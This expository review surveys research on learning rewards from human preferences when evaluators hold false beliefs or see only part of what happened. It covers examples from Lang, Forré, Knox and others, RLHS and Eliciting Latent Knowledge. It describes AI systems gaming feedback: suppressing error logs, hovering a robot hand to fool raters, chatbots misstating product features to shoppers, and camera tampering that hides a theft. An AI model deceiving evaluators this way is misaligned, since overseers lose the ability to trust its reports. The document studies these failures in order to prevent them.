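The assumption that V depends only on the last state is harder to defend. Suppose two clips end in the same cell, but the robot stumbles in one of them. A person who concludes that the robot is clumsy will expect less of it afterwards, so the values of V no longer cancel out, and the learner may infer that the person dislikes stumbling in itself. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who revise their beliefs about the dynamics as they watch, but the theorem does not cover such people.

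A simulation also tested the method with two artificial evaluators. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner saw their choices between short random clips and estimated a reward and a value for every cell. It recovered the same reward function from both evaluators, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

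That is a lot of feedback for 25 cells, although a learner that generalised between similar cells might need less. Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied an evaluator's values by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then had more influence on each choice. Learning was faster when evaluators saw only clips that ended in the same cell, especially when the values were large. Developers could use this method in a small grid, but two conversations or two games of chess rarely end in the same state.

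### Which rule do people follow?

The artificial evaluators followed the bootstrapped rule exactly, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens if people follow a different rule. If people judge by partial return, a bootstrapped learner still recovers the right goal by setting every value to zero. If they judge by cumulative advantage and have true beliefs about the dynamics, it learns a reward that leads to the right behaviour. But if they judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, the bootstrapped learner fails like the others. It can reproduce their choices perfectly by treating each misjudged advantage as a reward, and the robot again ends up pushing against the left edge.

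This failure requires a rather odd evaluator, who sees the robot push against the edge and stay put but still rates the move by where they expected it to lead. Someone who scores the clip by the cells they see will count the step as wasted. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the clip's first state to cover that version of the advantage rule.

Knox and colleagues tested how well partial return and cumulative advantage predicted 1,812 judgements from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Cumulative advantage typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (average cross-entropies of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the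 clip that left the van better placed than it had been at the start.

People look beyond the end of a clip, but the study provides little evidence about those with false beliefs, because the participants first learned the rules of the game by playing it. Knox and colleagues also removed anyone who did poorly on a test of understanding.

An experimenter could distinguish the advantage rule from the bootstrapped rule by showing clips with different starting points. In the row of nine cells, one clip might show a robot that starts next to the treasure and steps away from it, while another shows a robot that starts in the second cell and steps towards it. The first robot has the higher bootstrapped return (7 compared with 4) because it is in a better position, but the second has the higher advantage (0 compared with −2) because it made the better move.

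Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Knox's slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, include the example question "Which shows better behavior?", which seems to invite people to judge the decisions. Developers who want to use the bootstrapped rule may need to ask a different question.

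### When a learner mistakes means for ends

Standard RLHF has no value term, so if people judge by bootstrapped return, their expectations end up in the learned reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for comparisons between single steps that start from the same state. Because the starting state is the same, the person's choice depends on the values of the two states that follow. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function equals the person's value function, up to a constant. It therefore treats states that are useful for reaching the goal as goals in themselves.

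Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how badly this can go, even though rewarding the system for progress might seem harmless or even helpful. In a version with specific numbers, the system gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, then has to wait an average of 100 steps before it can try again. On the way to the goal it passes through a halfway state, where it can stay indefinitely and gets a reward of −1 per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy earns about 0.97 per step.

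If the learned reward for the halfway state is +1 instead of −1, staying there earns a learned reward of 1 per step. Going on to the goal earns 101 over 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step. The system therefore stays in the halfway state permanently and loses 1 per step in true reward, the worst possible average. A learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value is enough to cause this.

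The theorem for this example shows that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. In a given environment, though, a small enough amount may do no harm. Marklund and colleagues expect problems where high-reward states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. They cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. They have not proved a general theorem for such environments, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than a simple mixture.

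In the three-state example, the person's expectations are correct. The harm occurs because the learner ignores those expectations, so better-informed evaluators would not prevent it.

The result is different if people judge by cumulative advantage but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the learner then treats advantages as rewards. Knox explains that the best policies stay the same if the person's beliefs are true and the learner finds the advantages exactly. For example, staying in the halfway state loses 1 and gives up the average of 0.97, so its advantage is about −1.97 and the system moves on. In practice, comparisons of clips of equal length don't determine what constant the learner should add to every step's reward. If the constant is too large, a robot may avoid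 the treasure so that the episode never ends.

Knox argues that the reward model in RLHF for chatbots is better understood as an estimate of advantage. Developers train a chatbot to give the reply with the highest immediate score, without planning over the rest of the conversation. On this account, an evaluator's beliefs about how the conversation will continue directly affect what the chatbot says. If evaluators wrongly expect a reassuring reply to make a user see a doctor, training favours reassurance, and no later planning step can correct the mistake.

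### Expectations about the system's abilities

The advantage rule of Knox and colleagues assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the clip. Dandekar and colleagues instead use whatever behaviour the evaluator expects, which fits their finding that videos of good and bad driving can shift preferences. They also propose that evaluators should hold the beliefs that would lead to the best trained policy, given the clips available. For the car on the cliff road, evaluators would judge the short route by how well the car will be able to drive after training.

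They prove a limit on the harm from departing from this ideal. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Each visit to the state can lose at most δ, and the discounted number of visits cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ). With a δ of 2 and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 20.

The theorem assumes that evaluators compare single steps without random error, and that training produces a policy that respects every preference and handles each state separately. If an evaluator makes several errors in different states, the largest one sets the limit. Errors in the same state can add up. An evaluator who overrates a bad action by 2 and underrates the best action by 2 may prefer an action that is almost 4 worse, so the limit doubles. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a version for noisy choices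 and one that gives less weight to rarely visited states. None of these versions covers neural networks, in which an error about one state can change behaviour in others.

They therefore ran a simulation with a broader kind of policy, on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes acted at random, and an artificial evaluator compared its paths while assuming a certain rate of random actions. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

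| Evaluator assumes | Really 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gives the best result in three of the four columns. When actions are often random, an evaluator who assumes perfect control teaches the agent to walk too close to the cliffs. But when 10% of actions are random, the agent does better with an evaluator who assumes none are (3.11) than with one who is right (1.47). Assuming 10% is worse than assuming 0% in every column, even when 50% of actions are random and 10% is closer to the truth. These results weaken the practical advice to bring evaluators' beliefs closer to the truth, because a partial correction could make the trained system worse. They do not contradict the theorem, which only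 limits the loss.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that evaluators extrapolate from the policy they are watching, which requires less knowledge than imagining perfect behaviour. Its algorithm uses the evaluator's estimate of the future to improve the policy, whereas the bootstrapped learner discards it, so the estimate has to be roughly right. If the estimate is off by at most ν, a clip of L steps reduces the error to at most γᴸ⁻¹ν, because the estimate covers only what happens after the clip and is discounted by γ at each step. With a γ of 0.99, this limit is about 4% below ν for clips of 5 steps and 39% below for clips of 50.

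When clips are longer, evaluators can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues found that the best clip length increased with the total viewing time allowed. The artificial evaluators in their robot experiments estimated the future from what happened later in each run, so the experiments did not test how the algorithm performs when evaluators have false beliefs.

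### Using people's expectations to correct the system

When a person and a system disagree about what comes next, the system may be the one that is wrong. Some systems plan with a world model, a program that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through walls, the robot will plan routes through them.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to correct such errors with human comparisons. They would ask people which of two predicted clips is more physically realistic. In a maze, for example, one clip reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. Someone who judges success at the task may prefer the first, which would reinforce the error. Someone who judges realism should prefer the second. The method keeps the usual choice formula but replaces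 the return with

Σ log T(next state | state, action)

where T is the probability that the world model gives to each step. Training changes T until the clips that people find realistic are more probable.

Learning dynamics from scratch takes many comparisons. On four small puzzles, the world model needed about a million to match or beat what it could learn from 1,000 observed steps. RENEW instead starts with a trained model and collects comparisons on the steps where the predictions of several versions of the model differ most. With 1,600 comparisons in a 10-by-10 maze, it raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when comparisons were chosen without regard to these differences.

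A program that knew the true dynamics made all of these comparisons, so the experiments assume that the evaluator's expectations are right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues limit the idea to obvious errors that people recognise easily, such as objects that pass through walls. The assumption is less safe for finer points of physics. The Lunar Lander players who seemed to underestimate gravity might have rated a spacecraft that falls too slowly as more realistic.

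Someone who thinks the treasure grid wraps around would also find it realistic for the robot to leave on the left and reappear on the right. RENEW would train this error into a world model that had been correct, whereas a bootstrapped learner would attribute the expectation to the person's value function and ignore it when planning. The comparisons alone cannot show whether the person or the model is wrong. In the treasure grid, the robot could find out by trying to cross the left edge, which would take a few steps, but the same kind of test on a cliff road could destroy the car.

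## How much can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs are known?

Most of the learners described so far relied on guesses about the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues also ask what a learner could achieve if it were given those beliefs. The evaluator still sees only part of what happened and makes noisily rational choices, but the learner now has the probability the evaluator assigns to each trajectory given each observation. Even with this information and unlimited comparisons, the learner cannot always work out what the evaluator wants.

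### What the feedback leaves open

In the example of the agent that installs CUDA, a successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator cannot tell the two outcomes apart, so their choices depend only on the average of the two returns, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

Suppose the evaluator sees the confirmation and thinks a normal success and a suppressed one are equally likely. Both actually have a return of 11, so the evaluator expects a return of 11. They would also expect 11 if a normal success had a return of −89 and a suppressed one had a return of 111. The evaluator would make the same choices either way, so the learner can't tell which returns are right, however many comparisons it sees.

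Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if it would produce exactly the feedback that the evaluator gives. Their Theorem 5.2 describes all such functions. Each equals the true return function plus a change that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes, and the learner must be able to produce it by changing the rewards of individual states. A constant can also be added to every return, but this does no harm. The ambiguity is the set of changes that meet both conditions.

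The same result has a compact form in linear algebra. The belief matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and its entries are the evaluator's probabilities. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives the value that each observation appears to have. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every list of changes that B turns into zeros. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards of the states in each trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some choice of rewards can produce. The feedback-compatible return functions are then

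G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in both ker B and im Γ

and c is a constant. The proof is short. Choice frequencies reveal the differences between the apparent values of observations. Two return functions that give every observation the same apparent value can differ only by something in the kernel. In the CUDA example, the row for the confirmation contains two entries of 0.5, and the changes of −100 and +100 cancel out.

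If the evaluator sees everything, B leaves every list of returns unchanged. The kernel then contains only the list of zeros, so unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a constant, as stated earlier. If observations are deterministic and some trajectories look the same, there are fewer observations than trajectories, so the kernel always contains harmful changes. The second condition then determines whether the learner can still recover the return.

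### When other logs fill the gap

In the NumPy example, a quiet success looks the same as skipping NumPy, so the learner can again infer only an average of two returns from the feedback. This time, it can work out one of the two from other logs. Attempts to install NumPy can fail visibly with or without Python, and the difference in return between those two logs is the value of Python. Adding that value to the return for doing nothing gives the return for installing Python and skipping NumPy.

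The learner can then solve for the other return. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the silent log looks worth 4.5 more to them than installing only Python. The learner can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover, without ambiguity, the correct value of 5 for NumPy.

The calculation works because the return is a sum of state rewards, so Python adds the same amount in every trajectory. If the evaluator valued Python only when NumPy came with it, the learner would get the wrong answer. The method also fails for CUDA, because even an empty log might come from a failed installation. No log gives the learner the value of doing nothing, which it would need as a baseline.

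Noise can be less of a problem than missing information. Lang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the return from noisy observations of a trajectory if the evaluator applies Bayes' rule and considers every trajectory possible, and if the trajectories produce linearly independent patterns of observations. Linear independence means, roughly, that no trajectory's pattern is a blend of the others. The learner does not need to know which observation the evaluator saw.

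One of their examples shows why blends matter. Three states produce three possible readings with these probabilities:

| State | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

C's pattern is exactly halfway between those of A and B. If the evaluator starts out thinking that the states are equally likely, adding 1 to the values of A and B and subtracting 2 from the value of C changes none of the evaluator's judgements. So the learner cannot recover a state's value from judgements based on one reading each, even though many readings of the same state would be enough to identify it.

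### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues also ran their simulations of the two installation examples with a belief-aware learner. They gave it the correct belief matrix, and it fitted the evaluator's choices to the expected returns under the evaluator's beliefs rather than to the actual returns.

| Case | Best policy | Ordinary learner | Belief-aware learner | Ambiguity remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
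| CUDA: 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion of hidden errors | Install normally | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Yes |
| CUDA: 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Skip | Install normally | Skip | Yes |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 90% trust that silence means success | Install normally | Skip | Install normally | No |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Install normally | Install with a verbose log | Install normally | No |

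The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three cases, while the ordinary learner never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback did not rule out goals that would have led to a worse policy. The two NumPy cases are better evidence for the method, since the theorem predicts that the learner will succeed there.

In the failed case, the ambiguity also affects the log that mentions only the drivers. At 50% suspicion, the evaluator values this log at −2, so returns of −2 for both skipping CUDA and a hidden failure would fit the feedback as well as the true returns. A learner that settled on those values would prefer a hidden failure to an open one (worth −4), so it would suppress errors as the ordinary learner does.

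Developers could not confirm the three successes by asking the same evaluator. In the second CUDA case, the evaluator would still suspect a hidden failure and prefer the ordinary learner's policy. In both NumPy cases, the better policy would also look worse to the evaluator. Someone would have to check what the agent did to see the improvement.

### When a compatible goal is worse than ordinary RLHF

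Lang and colleagues warn that some feedback-compatible goals lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. One example is the goal that assigns returns of −89 and 111 to the two kinds of CUDA success. If an installation succeeds 10% of the time, suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.1 × 111 + 0.9 × (−5), or 6.6, so a learner with this goal will suppress them. The true average return of doing so is −3.4. The ordinary RLHF learner at 90% suspicion installs CUDA normally and gets −2.5.

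Knowing the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the learner also needs a good way to choose among the goals that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that favour safe goals or act conservatively when the goal is uncertain.

Extreme caution can backfire. In the CUDA example, the feedback sets no lower limit on the return for doing nothing, installing only the drivers or installing CUDA successfully. The only policy with a certain return is to attempt CUDA without the drivers, which fails visibly and is worth −5. A learner that always prepared for the worst goal compatible with the feedback would therefore choose to fail. To behave sensibly, such a learner would need some limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

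Developers could also collect more information. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap judgements of partial observations with a smaller number of expensive judgements of the full record. In the CUDA example, a comparison method that showed whether the agent had suppressed errors would separate the outcomes that the confirmation does not distinguish.

### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

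In practice nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 concerns a learner that uses a slightly wrong belief matrix in a case where the correct matrix would leave no ambiguity. If the error in the matrix has size ρ and is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns. Q depends on how strongly differences in return show up in the evaluator's estimates. Halving the error in the matrix halves the limit, and the same limit applies to the error in any policy's average return. With accurate enough beliefs, the learner will therefore choose a policy that is close to the best.

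The beliefs must be known far more accurately for some evaluators than for others. The formula in the proof gives Q = 13 for an evaluator who sees everything. If some differences in return appear to the evaluator at only a tenth of their size and none are magnified, Q is about 120,000. In that case the theorem applies only for ρ up to about 0.0025, and at that value it still allows an error 300 times the size of the returns.

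The NumPy example shows the effect on a smaller scale. If the evaluator's trust is really 90% and the learner assumes 85%, it divides 4.5 by 0.85 and values NumPy at about 5.3 instead of 5. If the trust is really 10% and the learner assumes 5%, it divides 0.5 by 0.05 and gets 10. The assumed trust is off by five percentage points in both cases, but this distorts the estimate much more when the evaluator rarely has the outcome in mind.

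These results assume that the learner sees everything. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that sees only part of the state. The learner estimates the hidden state step by step with Bayes' rule, using a model of the dynamics learned from data. Errors in that model affect every update, so they can build up over a trajectory. The analysis covers the learner's own beliefs about the state and does not model an evaluator's false beliefs.

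Under certain conditions, they prove that the average error in the learner's beliefs after t steps is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here c is a limit on the new error at each step, and α is a limit on how much of the old error carries over. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next state from any two current states, and is 1 if the current state has no effect on the next. κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. With κ_P at 0.8 and κ_Φ at 0.5, α is 0.5 and the total error never exceeds 2c. If κ_P falls to 0.5, α rises to 1.25 and the theorem, which requires α to be below 1, no longer applies.

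This requirement excludes many cases that matter for oversight. If a hidden fault stays in place until someone repairs it, the predictions for a faulty system and a sound one barely overlap. κ_P is then close to 0, so α is near 1 or above it.

Zolnouri and Cayci also derive an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. One part of this limit shrinks as people answer more comparisons. Another part comes from the faulty model of the dynamics and remains even with more comparisons. A third comes from a term that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features. A developer with a poor model of the environment may therefore gain more from improving it than from paying for more feedback.

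### From trajectories to features

Nobody could write out a belief matrix for a realistic task, which is why Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features instead of whole trajectories. Their human belief model has four parts:

- a list of features
- how strongly each feature is really present in each trajectory
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present after each observation
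- any limits on how the evaluator might value the features

The evaluator's preferences are represented by the value they place on each feature. The main theory assumes that the evaluator can score each observation directly, weighting each value by how strong they believe the feature is. Once the learner has found the values, it can weight them by the features' real strengths to get the true return of any trajectory.

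In one of their examples, a learner wants to create stories for a child called Alice. It knows which four features children care about and how strongly each is present in four stories. Alice scores the stories as follows:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
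| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Tripling the second score and subtracting the fourth cancels every feature except moral lessons, which Alice values at −1. The other scores then show that she values a non-linear plot at 2, scariness at 1 and rule-breaking at −2. From these four scores, the learner can predict her opinion of any story in which it can measure the same features.

Without the third story, the learner could not find the value of scariness. But if it started with the assumption that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it could infer a value of 1 for scariness from the −1 for moral lessons. The fourth part of the model provides such assumptions, which can make up for missing feedback if they are true.

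### Every harm must sometimes be noticed

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if perfect knowledge of the evaluator's scores would leave no ambiguity about the return. A model is complete if the learner can write the real features of every trajectory as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they see in various observations. If the learner knows nothing in advance about the evaluator's values, this condition is also necessary.

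The evaluator must therefore notice each kind of harm at least some of the time. Suppose a coding agent's programs may contain security vulnerabilities and the evaluator never spots one. The evaluator would then give the same scores whether they hated vulnerabilities or liked them, so a learner could assign vulnerabilities a positive value and still fit the feedback perfectly.

The learner can recover the true return even if the evaluator sometimes misses the harm. For example, an evaluator might give 3 to a valid program that looks secure and −7 to one in which they notice a vulnerability. The learner can infer from the difference that the vulnerability is worth −10. If it knows that the evaluator missed another such vulnerability in a program they scored at 3, it can correct that program's return to −7.

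Noticing a harm now and then may still not be enough. If the evaluator only ever spots vulnerabilities in programs that also look complicated, we can't tell from the scores which of the two they dislike. The evaluator has to see enough variety to separate the features. If a harm were beyond all human understanding, the condition would fail however accurate the belief model was.

### Using a stand-in for the true belief model

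Developers do not have a list of the features that people think in. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can use a different belief model as a stand-in for the true one. They say one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and evaluator scores that the other can produce. The two models need not use the same features. If the stand-in covers the true model and is complete, any values that fit the evaluator's scores will give the correct returns.

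Belief modelling helps only if the model is easier to specify than the goal. A stand-in can be too simple to help, for instance if it has a single feature, goodness, whose real strength is the true return and whose believed strength is the evaluator's score. This stand-in would cover the truth in that one case, but the developer would have to know the true return to build it.

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid, based on OpenAI's robot hand. At each step, the hand can move in one of four directions or press. A press earns 1 if the hand is on the same square as the button. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they can tell which column each is in but not which row. They also see when the hand presses.

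The evaluator ignores the grid's orientation and distinguishes only three arrangements: the hand is on the button's square, next to it, or diagonally opposite. The researchers consider two stand-ins that instead use all 16 combinations of hand and button positions. Both assume that only presses can earn a reward.

The first stand-in also assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change an arrangement's reward. It covers the evaluator's model and is complete. In one observation, the hand must have been diagonally opposite the button during the press, so the learner can find the value of such a press. In another, the only further possibility is a press with the hand on a square next to the button, so the learner can find that value next. A third observation then gives the value of pressing the button itself.

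The other stand-in lets every arrangement have its own reward. It allows everything the first one allows, so it also covers the evaluator's model, but it is not complete. A learner could add 1 to the reward for a press in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image, with the top and bottom rows swapped. The two arrangements look the same from below and the evaluator considers them equally likely, so the changes cancel out in every score.

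Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a stand-in that allows too few goals may leave out the true one, while one that allows too many may leave the feedback ambiguous. Covering also still requires knowing what the evaluator believes. Both stand-ins in the grid example use the evaluator's exact beliefs about which trajectories could have produced each view, but not the evaluator's own way of describing those trajectories.

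### A proposal based on foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest building a stand-in from foundation models, such as large language models, which are trained on broad data. When such a model processes a text or a video, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. Researchers have found that weighted sums of activations often correspond to concepts people understand. A foundation model might therefore contain the features that matter to an evaluator, even if nobody can list them.

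The proposal has five steps:

1. One foundation model processes the full record of what the system did. Its activations stand for the features that are really present.
2. An adapted version of the model processes only what the evaluator saw. Its activations should stand for the features that the evaluator believes are present.
3. The evaluator scores or compares the observations.
4. Developers train a reward probe, which has one weight for each activation, to predict the evaluator's feedback from the adapted model's activations.
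5. Developers apply the same weights to the first model's activations to score full trajectories, and train the system on those scores.

In the robot hand example, the adapted model should represent a successful grasp when it processes the video of the hovering hand. If it represents a grasp at a strength of 0.9 and the evaluator's score is 1.8, the probe learns a weight of 2 for grasping. The full record shows that the hand grasped nothing, so the first model represents a grasp at a strength of 0. With the learned weight, hovering therefore scores 0 and a real grasp scores 2.

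This depends on the adapted model representing the evaluator's mistake internally. If its activations instead represent the hand as hovering when the evaluator gives a score of 1.8, the probe will learn to reward hovering. It will then reward hovering when applied to the full record, which is the same error ordinary RLHF makes.

### Can a model share a person's blind spots?

Lang and Forré call the adapted model the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest several ways to build it.

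The simplest option is to use the same model twice and give it only the evaluator's observations while training the probe. This is nearly the same as ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model no longer sees what was hidden from the evaluator. Lang and Forré recommend it for early experiments in which people lack information but understand what they see as well as the model does. But a model that sees the same log as the evaluator may not judge a hidden error to be equally likely. In the CUDA example, the evaluator could put the probability of a hidden error at 10% or 90%, and the model would have to match that estimate without being told.

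When the evaluator also lacks skill, developers could tell the model to think about its input as a typical human evaluator would, or fine-tune it to do so. Existing research does not settle whether this would change the model's activations in the right way. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even though the model's output was false. A model that imitates a mistaken person might likewise still represent the truth internally. Lang and Forré also cite Centaur, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose activations helped to predict brain activity in people doing the same task. This is more encouraging, but it does not show that a model can represent a particular person's false belief about a particular video.

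Developers could also use an earlier checkpoint of the model, hoping it would miss the same things as people. Limited skill alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a weak model may fail at tasks people find easy and notice details they overlook. A probe trained on the early checkpoint must also work on the final model, and it will measure something else there if training has changed which activations represent a grasp.

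The first model must also recognise the relevant features in the full record. If it cannot distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones, it cannot apply the evaluator's preference for correct proofs. The evaluator's observations must be varied enough to determine the weights for all the activations that matter.

Comparisons make this harder than direct scores do, because they reveal only differences. If every program the evaluator sees is valid, comparing them cannot show how much validity is worth, and the probe may misjudge the first invalid program it is given. Lang and Forré prove that this problem disappears if the total strength of the features is constant, but foundation model activations usually do not have that property.

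A probe that works well at first may fail later. It learns from what evaluators saw but must score full records. Training the system on the probe's scores also changes the system's behaviour, so the probe increasingly has to score trajectories unlike those it learned from. Lang and Forré point out that a return function can seem accurate before this training and still lead to a poor policy.

One proposal is to test the whole method first on synthetic evaluators with known beliefs, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. Researchers could then vary how much the evaluators see and compare the results with ordinary RLHF.

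Researchers could also test the adapted model on its own by training a sparse autoencoder on the original model and applying it to the adapted one. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into features people can interpret. For the robot hand, researchers would look for a feature that represents grasping and check whether it activates when the adapted model processes the video that fooled the evaluators.

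## What should a system do when it thinks the person is mistaken?

Even a system with an accurate belief model has to decide what to do when a person's judgement rests on a mistake. Suppose an AI system manages a patient's medicines and recommends a drug for chronic pain. The patient refuses because they wrongly think the drug is addictive. The system could explain that the drug is not addictive and ask again, or it could accept the refusal. It could also infer that the patient wants pain relief without addiction, and add the drug to their pill box anyway.

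Developers have similar options when they suspect that an evaluator's rating rests on a false belief. They can inform the evaluator and collect a new rating, train on the original rating, or train on the goal they infer the evaluator had.

### Feedback after the consequences

In ordinary RLHF, people often rate advice as soon as they have read it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. *RLHS* proposes showing them the consequences first. It distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation with a chatbot:

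- The foresight value is the user's average utility over the situations that the user believes they may be in.
- The hindsight value is the user's average utility over the situations that a world model predicts.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this does not raise the hindsight value if the world model makes its predictions without the conversation as input. The world model may still be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so training does not reward the chatbot for misleading people.

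Real consequences may be slow or harmful, so the method simulates them. A language model predicts what the user will do with the advice and what will happen next, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving feedback.

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advised shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot had access to the products' features. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product −1. Buying a suitable one had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

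With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

A larger language model played the customer and gave the training feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots.

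| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide here because, as the first row shows, people liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

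Showing a patient the consequences of a drug is harder than showing a shopper whether a television has 8K resolution, because a drug's effects may take years to appear and depend on much else in the patient's life. *RLHS* acknowledges that long, complex processes will need more elaborate simulations. The world model could also be wrong in the same way as the patient, and it would then simulate an addiction and seem to confirm their fear.

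In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone who had wrongly rejected a suitable product had no reason to change their rating. Similarly, to find out whether refusing the drug was a mistake, a patient would need to see what would have happened if they had taken it.

### Getting the system to report what it knows

The system can correct the patient only if its answers reflect what it has worked out about the drug. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a model to give such answers. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose forecast looks best to people.

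Some of these plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The prediction model must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the false picture accurately. People could therefore reject such plans if they could ask the model whether the diamond was really there and get an honest answer.

Developers could add a component called a reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal information to answer questions. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers, and hope that it also answered honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

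- A direct translator converts what the prediction model represents into terms that people use.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions, and gives that as the answer.

The human simulator, like the evaluation simulator described earlier, differs from an honest system only where a person would be mistaken. After undetectable tampering, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

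A medical system could fail in the same way. If developers train it on answers from people who think the drug is addictive, a human simulator will give the patient the same answer, even if the prediction model forecasts a recovery with no sign of addiction. Asking the patient again would then only strengthen their refusal.

A human simulator would be useful for modelling what people believe, but it becomes dangerous when developers treat its output as fact.

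Adding cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu support this but do not want to rely on it, since a capable enough system might fool all the cameras. They also think it is a bad sign if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes another idea. Developers would compare two worlds that produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also pass by basing its answers partly on some irrelevant hidden detail.

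The 2021 report is a theoretical argument about what training could produce and does not estimate how often it would produce a human simulator. It assumes that the prediction model and the person both reason with simple networks of probabilities. The researchers accept that real systems are messier but doubt that this would make honest reporters easier to train.

### Informing evaluators without steering them

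Evaluators may also need information about the system they are training. Dandekar and colleagues found that videos of good and bad driving can shift preferences. They recommend telling evaluators about the system's known limitations, such as a car that cannot turn sharply, although evaluators may need technical knowledge to use this information. They also recommend alternating between training and collecting feedback, and showing evaluators the system's current behaviour before each round.

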